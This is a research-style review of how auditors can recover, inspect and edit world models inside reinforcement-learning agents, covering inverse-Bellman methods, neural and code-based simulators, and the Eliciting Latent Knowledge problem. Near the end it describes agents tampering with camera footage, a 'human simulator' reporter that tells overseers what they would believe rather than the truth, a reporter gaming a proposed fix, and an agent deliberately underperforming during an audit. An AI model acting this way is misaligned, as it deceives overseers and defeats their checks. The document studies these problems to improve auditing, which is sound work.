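The original theorem assumes a finite world that the agent observes fully, with fixed rules and a way to get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below a half, and to worlds that agents observe only partly.

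The result for hidden states is less useful than it sounds. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. After the first choice, the agent can move at random and will eventually complete all 25 trials, though it may not be able to tell that it has achieved the goal. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without any information about the hidden dynamics. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

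Another weakness is that the theorem requires competence across a whole set of goals, while real agents tend to be good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that where an agent isn't competent, a different world can explain the same choices equally well, so no method based on choices alone can guarantee recovering the true probabilities. The paper instead certifies separate parts of the model, such as bottlenecks an agent must pass through to succeed.

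### Solving for the dynamics

Many model-free agents learn Q-values, which are the values of taking each possible action in a state. Like the values of states described earlier, they obey a version of the Bellman equation:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = average of [*r*(*s*′) + *γV*(*s*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state, *r* is the reward for reaching it, *V* is its value and *γ* is the discount. Ordinary Q-learning uses experience of the next states to solve this equation for *Q*.

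Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, used the Bellman equation to infer transitions in deterministic worlds. If *Q* and the rewards are known, the next state must be one whose value satisfies the equation. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extended the idea to agents trained on several goals and to worlds with random transitions. Their method, P-learning, solves for the transition probabilities, *P*, by adjusting an initial guess until the equation fits the agent's Q-values as closely as possible.

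A small maze shows why the number of goals matters. Four rooms form a square, with A and B in the top row and C and D below them. The agent can move between rooms that share a side. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal room, where the episode ends, and the discount is 0.9. The table shows the value of moving into each room.

| Room the move leads to | Goal is D | Goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.9 |
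| B | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| D | 1 | 0.9 |

Suppose the agent is in A and its Q-value for "right" is 0.9 when the goal is D. The move could lead to either B or C and have that value, so the auditor can't tell which room it leads to. This is the value equivalence problem seen with MuZero, where models with different dynamics give the same values. If the agent has also learned to reach B, its Q-value for "right" with that goal is 1, and only B is consistent with both values.

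The problem is harder when actions have random outcomes. Suppose room A also has a trapdoor that leads to B or C with equal probability. The trapdoor's Q-values are 0.9 for goal D and 0.905 for goal B. But a trapdoor that leads back to A 50% of the time, to B 5% and to D 45% would have exactly the same two values. Adding room C as a third goal distinguishes the two trapdoors, because the first has a Q-value of 0.905 for that goal and the second about 0.896.

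Letcher and colleagues proved general versions of these results. In a finite deterministic world, one goal is enough for almost any reward function, because ties like the one between B and C are rare unless the rewards are very regular. Adding random noise to the rewards removes the ties. If actions have random outcomes, the general guarantee requires as many goals as there are states, but fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes. Learning one goal with many discounts or policies generally isn't enough.

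The researchers checked this in FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells. One goal with noisy rewards was enough to recover the deterministic version of the grid exactly. When wind could blow the agent off course, four goals were enough for nearly optimal planning, although the researchers also gave the method information about which cells were adjacent. When some cells teleported the agent to random places, 20 goals were enough, well below the 68 goals in the guarantee.

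### A robot arm with four goals

In Reacher, the task with a two-jointed arm, Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the arm's fingertip to four points. The agent's Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, where 0 is perfect. But the model that P-learning recovered from them had an error of only 0.00012. This may be because P-learning compares the agent's Q-values with one another, so errors that affect neighbouring states in the same way could largely cancel out.

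The low model error is also less impressive than it looks, because an arm moves very little in one time step. Even a model that predicted no movement would be nearly right, and P-learning started with a network that predicted almost no change.

Planning is a better test, because a planner needs to know what the actions do. The researchers trained new policies entirely inside the recovered model and then tested them in the real environment. The policies were nearly optimal for three goals the agent had never trained on: a more distant point, a pair of joint angles and a pair of joint velocities. The velocity result is the most surprising, since the agent's rewards had depended only on position. The agent's Q-values also contain information about velocity because an arm already moving towards a target gets there sooner.

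In MountainCar, the researchers compared an agent trained to reach certain positions with one trained to reach certain velocities. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But they used the same P-learning set-up for both agents, so the errors the two models share may come from the method.

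They also trained Reacher agents with 42 different network sizes. The rank correlation between an agent's return (its total discounted reward) and the error of its recovered model was −0.98, so agents that performed better almost always yielded more accurate models. This doesn't show that the better agents succeeded by using a better model, because more accurate Q-values both lead to better choices and give P-learning better data. Return and model accuracy would therefore rise together even if none of the agents simulated anything.

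### What the agent itself contains

A look-up table can pass these tests. Adamczyk applied the inverted equation to a table of precise Q-values and recovered the next state for every state and action. The table contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics, but it cannot compute the next state itself. The researcher's program does the reconstruction, as a powerful probe can.

Richens and colleagues likewise say their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. They add that the agent's activations must also encode the model, because the activations determine the policy. But the information may be spread over many decisions. Each either-or goal reveals one comparison, and the auditor must combine many comparisons to get a probability. The activations during any one decision may contain only that comparison, so the theorem doesn't guarantee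 that a probe would find the probability there.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) is a theoretical study of how much information about the world a single optimal policy contains. It makes no claim about the form of any internal model.

Neither method can test whether the agent uses the recovered model, because that model is separate from the agent and changing it doesn't affect the agent. By contrast, when researchers edited the Sokoban agent's planned route, they could see the agent go a different way. In Reacher, the planner that the researchers added reached the new velocities, while the agent had learned to pursue only its four position goals.

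### Auditing larger agents

A recovered model could help an auditor even if the agent never consults it. The auditor could run a proposed plan in the model and look for harmful results, or compare the model with the real world to find mistakes that affect the agent's choices. Several AI safety proposals depend on an accurate predictive model, and Richens and colleagues worry that agents will become capable in environments that people can't model. They see extracting a model from the agent as a possible solution, because the better an agent is at long-term goals, the more accurate the extracted model must be. Letcher and colleagues hope for auditing tools that would make it easier to repurpose agents trained on the wrong rewards.

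The most obvious obstacle for the method based on choices is the number of questions it requires. The 20-state world has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Asking 25 questions about each combination would take 50,000 in total, or about 10,000 if the auditor halves the range of *k* each time. A world described by 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million states and, with five actions, more than 5 trillion combinations. An auditor of such a world would have to choose a few important transitions or find a way to generalize from some to others.

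The agent must also be able to pursue the auditor's strange goals. A driving agent probably has no way to receive an instruction to make something happen at most 12 times out of 25. A language model can read such an instruction, but an agent that deliberately chose badly during the audit would violate the theorem's assumption that the agent is competent.

The auditor also has to decide which states to ask about. *Math for AI safety* (2026) raises this problem as the question of whose variables a recovered model uses. It also poses an open problem about recovering models from behaviour. The starting point is a related theorem about causal models, which assumes the agent can give unlimited exact answers.

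P-learning needs no special goals, but it requires the agent's Q-values and the reward functions it was trained on. A developer may have both, but an outside auditor often won't. Letcher and colleagues note that their work doesn't cover partially observed worlds or agents that don't learn Q-values, and that they haven't tested it on very large finite environments.

A good test of either method would be to plant an error in the simulator used for training. One team could train a model-free agent in a simulator where a door opens less often than in the real environment, and a second team could try to find the error from the agent's choices or Q-values without being told what to look for.

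## Building a simulator into the agent: what each kind of structure exposes

If the designers gave an agent an explicit simulator, an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct a model from the agent's choices. How much the auditor can read depends on what the simulator stores. The table shows five common designs.

| Design | Input | Stored state | Output | What a person can read directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
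| Neural network with a decoder | Pictures and actions | Unlabelled numbers or recent pictures | Predicted pictures and rewards | The pictures |
| Neural network without a decoder | Pictures and actions | Unlabelled numbers | Predicted numbers | Almost nothing |
| Object slots | Pictures and actions | A separate list of numbers for each object | The next lists | Sometimes, which object an action affects |
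| Program | Lists of objects or board positions, and actions | Named variables | Their next values | The state and the rules |
| Physics engine with fitted constants | Shapes, positions and forces | Named physical quantities | Their next values | The state, the rules and the constants |

### Models that draw their predictions

DreamerV3 splits its state into a recurrent part, *h*, which carries information from step to step, and a part *z* that describes the current moment. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the loop:

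1. The network updates *h* from the previous state and the latest action.
2. A predictor estimates *z* from *h* alone.
3. An encoder computes *z* with the help of the new picture.
4. A decoder draws the picture from *h* and *z*, while other parts predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

Training pulls the estimate in step 2 towards the encoder's result in step 3. The model can then skip step 3 and continue without new pictures, which produces a rollout. DreamerV3 uses these rollouts to train an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value.

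A person can watch a rollout as video, but the video isn't the agent's plan, because the actor chooses each action from the current *h* and *z* without running a new rollout first. The actor also never receives the decoded images, so they may leave out something that affects the action.

Two other models with decoders, IRIS and DIAMOND, learn to simulate Atari games. IRIS turns each picture into 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, and a transformer predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND is a diffusion model that generates the next picture from the last four. Yao and colleagues note that DIAMOND passes no hidden state forward, so those four pictures are its whole memory. An auditor can look at all four, but the model loses anything that left the screen more than four frames ago. In DreamerV3, by contrast, the lasting effects of an edit depended on *h*, which people can't read by eye.

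*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed IRIS and DIAMOND on Breakout and Pong. The table gives the R² of linear probes on Breakout, using each model's best layer.

| Variable | Raw picture | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The nearly perfect probe scores for the paddle and the game score are weak evidence about the models, because a probe on the raw picture does just as well. The ball is a better test. Both models clearly make its position easier to read, but the comparison with the raw picture exaggerates the gain. The raw-picture probe scores −1.31, while always guessing the average would score 0, so the probe is badly overfitted. In IRIS, the encoder that produces the tokens already reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal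 position, and the transformer raises this only to 0.85. Both models did much better on Pong, with scores of at least 0.95 for the ball.

Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the probes' directions and reports correlations above 0.95 between the strength of the push and the size of the change in the predicted tokens. These correlations don't show that a push for "ball further left" makes IRIS predict a ball further left. A stronger push in almost any direction should change the predictions more, and Zhang didn't use random directions for comparison. The study also didn't probe the ball's velocity, so it covers only part of the state that a simulator needs.

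DreamerV3's memory is harder to inspect than its pictures. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, searched for small circuits that store and use memories. Some circuits kept the agent's full performance with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters. Edits based on these circuits changed the agent's behaviour as intended 90% of the time on average. This greatly narrows the search for a memory, but someone still has to work out what the numbers in the circuit stand for.

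### Prediction without pictures

Models in the JEPA family (joint-embedding predictive architectures), such as V-JEPA and LeWorldModel, have no decoder. They learn to predict activations instead of pictures, so a rollout is a sequence of vectors. LeWorldModel's rollouts on CartPole were very consistent, but it often failed to control the pole.

Kim argues that using a decoder to reconstruct inputs becomes a liability when the model spends limited capacity on details that don't matter for action. But earlier versions of Dreamer without reconstruction did worse on difficult benchmarks. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) presents Dreamer-CDP as a version without reconstruction that avoids this drop in performance. If this result holds more widely, designers will have less reason to include a decoder, and auditors will lose the part of the model that is easiest to inspect.

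Researchers can add a decoder afterwards. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) does this for a robot navigation model that predicts the near future in codes it learned itself, which have no labels for a person to read. The added decoders recovered depth, free space and the layout of objects from the code for 0.4 seconds ahead. They were more accurate than decoders that used summary features from four existing image models, even though those models received the real future frame. Predicting these codes also reduced collisions from 18.05% of episodes to 13.45%, while predicting the summary features of an existing image model raised them to 22.00%.

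An added decoder is a kind of probe, so a clear picture doesn't show that the agent uses what the picture contains. Another problem is that editing a single number can change more than one variable. In the earlier code for the ball in the box, (*p* + *v*, *p* − *v*), position 3 and velocity 2 become (5, 1). Adding 2 to the first number gives (7, 1), which stands for position 4 and velocity 3.

A high probe score can hide this problem. *DSReg* (2026) adds a training method that tries to give each physical factor its own number. The method beat a standard JEPA method on all six tests that depended on individual numbers, such as editing one visual property or planning with a few variables. The two methods did about equally well on tests that could use any mixture of the numbers.

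Interpretability tools also differ from model to model. In *One Lens, Many Worlds*, Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built a common interface for them. Every world model must provide functions that encode an observation, advance the state, start an episode and sample a code. The interface also records which of five outputs the model has: pictures, reward, continuation, actions and values. DreamerV3 has all five, while I-JEPA, an image model, has none. Probes and edits written for the interface should run on both. But they have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, which takes no actions, and not yet on an agent's rollouts, which are a harder case.

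### One slot for each object

An object-slot model divides its state into lists of numbers called slots, ideally one for each object. The model can predict how each object moves and which objects affect each other. C-JEPA trains such a model by hiding an object's slots and making the model infer them from the other slots. This teaches it which objects tend to move together, but not which movements an action caused.

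*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) uses a simulator to separate the two. It saves the simulator's full state, runs the simulator from that state with and without an action, and trains the model to predict the difference. Suppose the ball in the box is at position 3 with velocity 2, and a push adds 1 to its velocity. A lamp beside the ball happens to flash whenever somebody pushes.

| | With push | Without push | Difference |
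|---|---|---|---|
| Ball after one step | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ball after two steps | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Lamp after one step | On | On | None |

Ordinary recordings would suggest that the push turns on the lamp. Here both runs share the same background conditions, so the lamp cancels out.

The slot version of Do-JEPA lets a person inspect how an action's effect spreads. The model first predicts what would happen without the action. A mask then distributes the action across slots, using weights that add up to 1, and gates control which slots can pass the effect on to others. In principle, an auditor can use the mask to see that a push acts first on the ball, and the gates to see that its effect can spread from the ball to a box.

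Resani and Shi tested this on a synthetic system with four objects arranged in a ring and three irrelevant variables. The irrelevant variables varied closely with the action during training, but that relationship was reversed in the test. The researchers first encouraged the mask to choose a single slot but didn't train it to choose the right one. In every test case, it chose an irrelevant variable and put all of its weight on the wrong slots, so an auditor reading the mask would have got a clear but completely false account of where the action entered.

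To fix this, the researchers used the paired runs to label which slot changed first. The mask then found the right object in 99.95% of cases. With similar labels for the order in which objects responded, the gates recovered all four connections in the ring. These labels require a simulator that can be saved and restarted exactly, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. The slots must also match the objects, and in this test the researchers supplied matching slots.

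### World models written as programs

A program avoids the matching problem because its variables have names. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model wrote a Python program that explained the agent's experience in small grid worlds. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a similar framework called "Code World Models". Python runs the simulator once the language model has written it, so the agent needs no further calls to the language model to predict what happens next (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

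A first attempt at the ball in the box might look like this:

```python
def next_state(position, velocity):
    position = position + velocity
    if position > 10:
        position = 10
        velocity = -velocity
    return position, velocity
```

Each recorded step is a test of the program. In the original example, a ball at 9 with velocity 2 is back at 9 one step later, with velocity −2. This program returns 10 and −2, so it fails the test. The language model receives the error and changes `position = 10` to `position = 20 - position`, which reflects 11 back to 9. The program now reproduces all five recorded steps.

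In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used this kind of repair loop for ten board and card games, four of them new. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules and five recorded games. The model wrote functions that list the legal moves, advance the state, detect the end of the game and calculate the rewards. A tree search then used the program to choose moves.

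In the five games without hidden information, the programs were accurate, and searching with them worked about as well as searching with the true rules. In nine of the ten games, the agent did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves without a program. Current language models may play much better without one. The program-based agent also ran 1,000 simulations per move, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the program and the search.

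Gin rummy was the main failure. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still predicted fewer than 80% of new transitions correctly, probably because the scoring has many stages. Hidden cards caused another problem, because the agent also needs a function to infer what the other player might hold. When the recordings never revealed hidden information, the function for a bargaining game passed every training test but was right on only 67% of new ones.

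Other projects start with less information. TheoryCoder, described in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026), begins with an empty function, which predicts that nothing changes. As prediction errors accumulate, a language model revises the function to remove them. *Mind-Studio* (2026) selects the recorded transitions that reveal most about the rules and keeps the program that works best on held-out recordings.

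A simulator written as a program is usually limited to one environment, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) notes, and someone must first turn images into named objects. *CASSANDRA* (2026) points out that WorldCoder assumes an environment without randomness. *Code World Model* (2026) describes a hybrid in which a coding agent maintains the state of a visual world in code and a video model draws it. An auditor can read that state in the code instead of extracting it from the video.

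"Code world model" is also the name of a different kind of system, CWM, a 32-billion-parameter language model that a team at Meta's FAIR laboratory released in 2025. *Agentic World Modeling* describes it as a model for research on code generation. The team trained it partly on records of Python programs running, so that it would learn to predict what code does. Its knowledge of execution is in its weights, so reading that knowledge requires the same tools as for any other language model.

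### Hundreds of small rules

WorldCoder's single program becomes hard to write and repair when a world has many kinds of object. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model write hundreds of short programs instead, each covering one regularity. One might predict that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing "left" on a platform gives a velocity of −2. The combined prediction is

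*p*(next) ∝ ∏ *pᵢ*(next)^*θᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that rule *i* gives to an outcome and *θᵢ* is its weight.

Suppose a good rule gives an 80% chance that the player moves, and a faulty one gives 10%. If both rules have a weight of 1, the scores for moving and staying are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the combined chance of moving is 31%. Lowering the faulty rule's weight to 0.1 raises the chance of moving to 76%. The method fits the weights to recorded play and deletes rules whose weights become very small.

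In Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game, WorldCoder's program had fewer than 100 lines. It let the player fly around the map and included a bullet-firing ability that the game doesn't have. PoE-World's program had more than 4,000 lines and captured the limits on movement around platforms and ladders. A person can read each line of it but probably can't follow the whole, and can't tell how much one rule matters without knowing its weight and the other rules that apply.

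It is also far from exact. On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, it predicted every object in the next frame correctly only 31% of the time, although it got 76% of individual object properties right. Adding rules that excluded physically impossible scenes barely changed the accuracy but increased the number of successful plans from two out of nine to five, apparently because blocking even a few impossible predictions helped the planner.

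### When the tests miss a rule

The repaired program for the ball passes every test but omits the left wall. At step 9, the ball should be back at position 1 after bouncing, but the program puts it at −1. The five recorded steps never reach that wall, so no test can reveal the omission.

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied this problem in a small board game where the side with more material wins if the game reaches the length limit. This rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A program that omits this rule can pass every test on random games and correctly predict more than 98% of the states in its own searches. An agent using such a program won 40.4% of its games against an agent with the true rules, compared with 49.5% when both had the true rules.

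If a rule appears in a fraction *q* of random games, the chance that it appears in none of *N* such games is (1 − *q*)^*N*. Multiplying this chance by the 9.1-point loss gives the expected harm from accepting a program that lacks the rule.

| Random games used as tests | Chance of missing the rule | Expected loss in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 8.0 points |
| 20 | 60% | 5.5 points |
| 100 | 8% | 0.7 points |

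More games make the omission easier to find, but not necessarily easier to fix. When the written rules left out the tiebreak, the language models didn't infer it from examples, even ones chosen to show it. Aguilar Martín concludes that they were translating rules rather than inferring them. This can't be true of every such system, since WorldCoder and PoE-World learn at least some rules from play, although those rules appear often, unlike the tiebreak.

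Tests of next-state predictions can also miss errors in a program's other functions. In a version of tic-tac-toe where players can't see the whole board, one program predicted every next state correctly but gave the right view of the board only 2% of the time. In another game, designed to expose this problem, a faulty function for inferring hidden states passed all 8,156 checks, but the agent using it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with one played by a competent planner revealed the fault.

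The readable code helps most after someone suspects a fault. A reader who knows that boxes have two walls can notice that the program has only one, a check that nobody can make on a list of unlabelled activations.

### Physics engines with fitted constants

An engineer who already knows the laws can write them by hand and fit only the unknown constants, such as mass or friction. The fitting is part of what control engineers call system identification, which Zhu treats as a classical counterpart to learning a world model. The engine runs with different constants, *θ*, and the engineer keeps those that minimize

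∑ₜ (observed positionₜ − simulated positionₜ(*θ*))².

This design exposes the most because every constant has a meaning. For example, an auditor can compare a fitted mass with the reading on a scale. Another such constant is the weight ratio between heavy and light blocks in the model of human tower judgments.

The main drawback is that fitting can't correct a wrong law. Suppose the ball starts at 3 with velocity 2 and loses a quarter of its velocity after every step, but the engineer assumes that friction removes a fixed amount. The ball's first two positions are 5 and 6.5, and a loss of 0.5 per step fits both exactly. After that, the engine predicts that the ball will stop at 8, but the real ball keeps going and reaches the wall at 10 during the eighth step. The engine's friction constant is still readable, even though the real ball doesn't lose a fixed amount of velocity per step.

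A network trained on enough recordings could learn the correct slowing without anyone specifying the law. A physics engine can include a learned term for whatever its equations miss, but that term needs the same probes and tests as any other learned component.

### Does structure improve prediction?

If a plain predictor does as well on new interventions as a model with built-in structure, the main argument for building in structure is readability. Resani and Shi's synthetic test compares the two directly. All three models in the table were trained on the difference between runs with and without the action, and the errors are in thousandths.

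| Model | Finds the affected object | Prediction error | Error in the action's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No routing of the action | Doesn't identify one | 2.67 | 0.35 |
| Routing without labels | 0% | 8.55 | 10 |
| Routing with labels | 99.95% | 3.43 | 0.93 |

The model without routing predicted best, even though the test reversed a correlation from training. Routing with labels accurately showed where the action entered, but it more than doubled the error in the predicted effect. Adding gates that matched the ring made the connections readable and raised the error in the direct effect about fourfold.

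Training on paired runs also helped a version of LeWorldModel without slots, lowering its error in predicted effects by 28.4% compared with a model that received the same runs as separate examples. The improvement therefore came from learning to compare outcomes and did not require dividing anything into objects. Training models on paired runs from scratch made ordinary predictions less accurate, but fine-tuning an existing model did not.

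These results support the view that claims for explicit structure are sometimes overstated, but they don't settle it, because the table reports one training run on a small artificial system. Kim's theoretical argument offers similar support. Recordings alone can't determine what would have happened under other actions, but object structure is only one way to supply the missing information. A model can also get it from interventions or causal assumptions.

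It may be the better option when data are scarce. PoE-World learned from fewer than 1,000 demonstration frames and at most 3,000 further steps. The table compares PoE-World with WorldCoder, which had similar data, and PPO, a standard model-free method. Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponent's.

| Agent | Pong | Pong with three balls and three opponents | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
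| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 |

PoE-World did best with little data and was the only method to score in Montezuma's Revenge, but with enough training PPO was far better at Pong. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of writing the model as code, because Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adjust an object detector by hand for each game and didn't train a neural world model on the same lists of objects.

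The two approaches can also work together. Piriyakulkij and colleagues trained PPO inside PoE-World's simulator before training it in the real version of Pong. It then needed about 200,000 steps in the real game to beat a random player, compared with a million without the simulator. The final policy was still a neural network, so its choices were no easier to read, even though the simulator was readable.

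## Auditing predictions and plans through an explicit simulator

An auditor examining an agent's next action wants to know what outcome the agent predicts and why it chose that action, and wants a warning if the prediction or the reason is wrong. Readable code like PoE-World's helps the auditor understand the prediction but doesn't explain the choices of a neural policy trained inside it. An explicit simulator reveals an agent's reasons only if the agent consults it before acting.

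### Consulted and unconsulted simulators

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an imaginary agent that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. It chooses what to do in four steps:

1. It considers many possible sequences of actions.
2. A learned predictor takes each sequence, together with the camera footage so far, and predicts what the camera will show.
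3. A second model, trained on people's ratings of such videos, scores each prediction.
4. The agent carries out the sequence with the best score.

Here the agent chooses its action by scoring the predicted video for each action sequence it considers. An auditor can record every sequence, along with its video and score, and see why the agent chose one over the rest. If the auditor changed the winning video enough to lower its score below the runner-up's, the agent would act differently.

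Dreamer's policy learned from imagined rollouts, but it acts without running new ones. An auditor can still run the policy inside the world model to forecast the agent's behaviour, but the agent didn't use that forecast to choose its actions. Deleting DreamerV3's reward predictor wouldn't change its next action, whereas the vault agent couldn't choose at all without its scores.

| Auditor's question | Agent that searches its simulator | Agent with a policy trained in a simulator |
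|---|---|---|
| What will happen next? | Read the chosen rollout | Run the policy inside the simulator |
| Why this action? | Compare the scores of the rollouts it considered | Study the policy network and its training |
| What happens if someone corrects a wrong prediction? | The next choice may change | The choice changes only after retraining |

Many agents fall somewhere in between. MuZero searches, but a network suggests which moves to explore and estimates the value of the positions the search reaches. Its rollouts therefore only partly explain its moves. A good plan may be missing from the record because the network never suggested it. Christiano and colleagues expect practical systems to add learned parts like these, and say that auditors would need to question each of them too.

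### Corrections that fade

An auditor who wants to know what an agent would predict if a cyclist were a metre further left has to change the simulator's state and run it. This is easy when the state has named variables. In a neural world model, the auditor has to edit activations, and the edit has to persist through every step of the plan. Most of the edits described so far were tested only on the next prediction.

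Yao and colleagues tested how long edits last in three world models: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, which uses a transformer. The tasks were CoinRun, balancing a pole on a cart, and the survival game Crafter. In each test, the model made four predictions, the researchers edited its activations once during the fifth, and the model then made eight more predictions without help.

They compared ten editing methods with a reference correction, which copies in the activations the model computes from the real frame. The table shows the percentage-point gain over no edit for four of the nine model-task combinations. The best editing method may differ between columns.

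| Model and task | Reference, edited step | Reference, next eight steps | Best editor, edited step | Best editor, next eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.2 | 10.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| STORM, pole on a cart | 12.1 | 8.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| DreamerV3, pole on a cart | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

The reference correction improved later predictions in all nine combinations and beat the best editor in eight, although its benefit shrank over time in five. The earlier CoinRun example, where the improvement shrank from 24.2 points to 8.7 over eight steps, was a single event with an unusually large gain.

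These results are discouraging for what-if questions. An auditor can't use the reference correction for an event that never happened, because there is no real frame to take the activations from. The auditor would have to use one of the ten editors instead, and most of their gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

Some edits were too weak, and others changed the activations in the wrong direction. Of the 90 combinations of editor, model and task, 68 did worse on new episodes or levels than on those used for tuning, and 25 went from helping to harming. The researchers fitted the editors on only 8 to 18 episodes or levels per task, so more data might help considerably.

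Training editors on later predictions might also help. Yao and colleagues trained one editor to improve the four predictions after the edit instead of the edited prediction. For DIAMOND on the pole task, the average gain over the next eight steps rose from 0.3 to 3.2 points. But on CoinRun, the same change turned a small gain into a loss. Overall, it improved the eight-step result in five of the nine combinations.

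*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* reports edits that last longer in a much simpler world, where two discs move and collide. The network's state, *z*, is a list of 192 numbers. To change a disc's velocity, the researchers add a combination of only four directions:

*z*\* = *z* + **U***c*.

The columns of **U** are the four directions, and *c* sets how much of each to add. A simple formula calculates *c* from the discs' true state and the requested change. After one edit, the network ran for 12 steps without further help.

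Four was the smallest number of directions that passed the researchers' tests. They then trained three new networks, and the method passed on two of them. On the third, it succeeded in 97% of cases with a collision but only 71% of cases without one. Random edits of the same size failed on all three. The method also handled changes to both parts of a disc's velocity at once, although the researchers had fitted it only on changes to one part.

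Edits to position failed the tests for selectivity, so an auditor could explore the effects of a change in velocity but not reliably those of a change in position. The set-up was also unusually favourable, because the researchers had trained the world model on examples of changed velocities and fitted the edits on 1,024 pairs of runs with and without a change. When Yao and colleagues tried the same kind of editor on their three models, its best average gain over eight steps was 1.1 points.

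### When the simulator is optional

Some developers give a language model a simulator as a tool that it can choose to call. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested this setup with nine models that accept images. At each step, the agent could act in the real environment or try an action in the simulator first. The tasks were Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake, finding a place in a house and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

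| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | nearly 100% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better on average with the simulator. GPT-5 improved most on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%, and in Sokoban, from 6% to 14%. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task. Agents that called the simulator more often also tended to fail more often, but the extra calls may not have caused the failures, because an agent may simulate more when a task is hard.

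In a second set of tasks, the models answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator to simulate what would happen. GPT-5 never used it, while other models often ran unclear simulations and then misread the results. They also tended to simulate only their first guess, so a plausible video could reinforce a mistake. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possible answers and comparing them.

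Newer models may use simulators much better, but the results show why an auditor can't treat a log of simulator calls as an explanation of the agent's choice. The agent may have ignored the simulator's output or acted for another reason. The auditor can test this directly by changing the output and checking whether the agent chooses differently.

### Reporting what a person would believe

Even if an agent consults its simulator, the auditor may not understand the simulated state. In the vault example, one plan might replace the diamond with a fake, and another might make the camera show an old picture. The predicted video looks normal in both cases. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the predictor correctly predicts how the tampering will affect the video, it must represent the tampering in some form.

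One option is to add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's activations. People would train it on cases they understand and hope that it also answers correctly in cases they don't. At least two kinds of reporter would fit the training answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* calls them the direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents, and the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

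| Is the diamond still there? | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | No | No | Yes |

If the training data include only the first two cases, both reporters get a perfect score. More examples of the same kind won't distinguish the reporters, and people can't label the third case correctly because the video fools them too.

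One proposed fix rewards reporters whose answers change when the predictor's activations change. This should give human simulators a low score, because their answers depend only on the video. But the Alignment Research Center found that a reporter could get around this by using the activations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the activations without being any more honest.

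The probes on Othello-GPT avoided this problem because a program supplied the true board for every position. The problem arises when labels come from people or sensors that can be fooled, which is likely in many of the cases where an auditor most needs the answer.

An explicit state removes the need for a reporter, because an auditor can read a variable such as `diamond_present` directly. But this moves the problem into the choice of variables. A program could update that variable in either of these ways:

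```python
diamond_present = camera_shows_diamond
diamond_present = diamond_present and not thief_took_diamond
```

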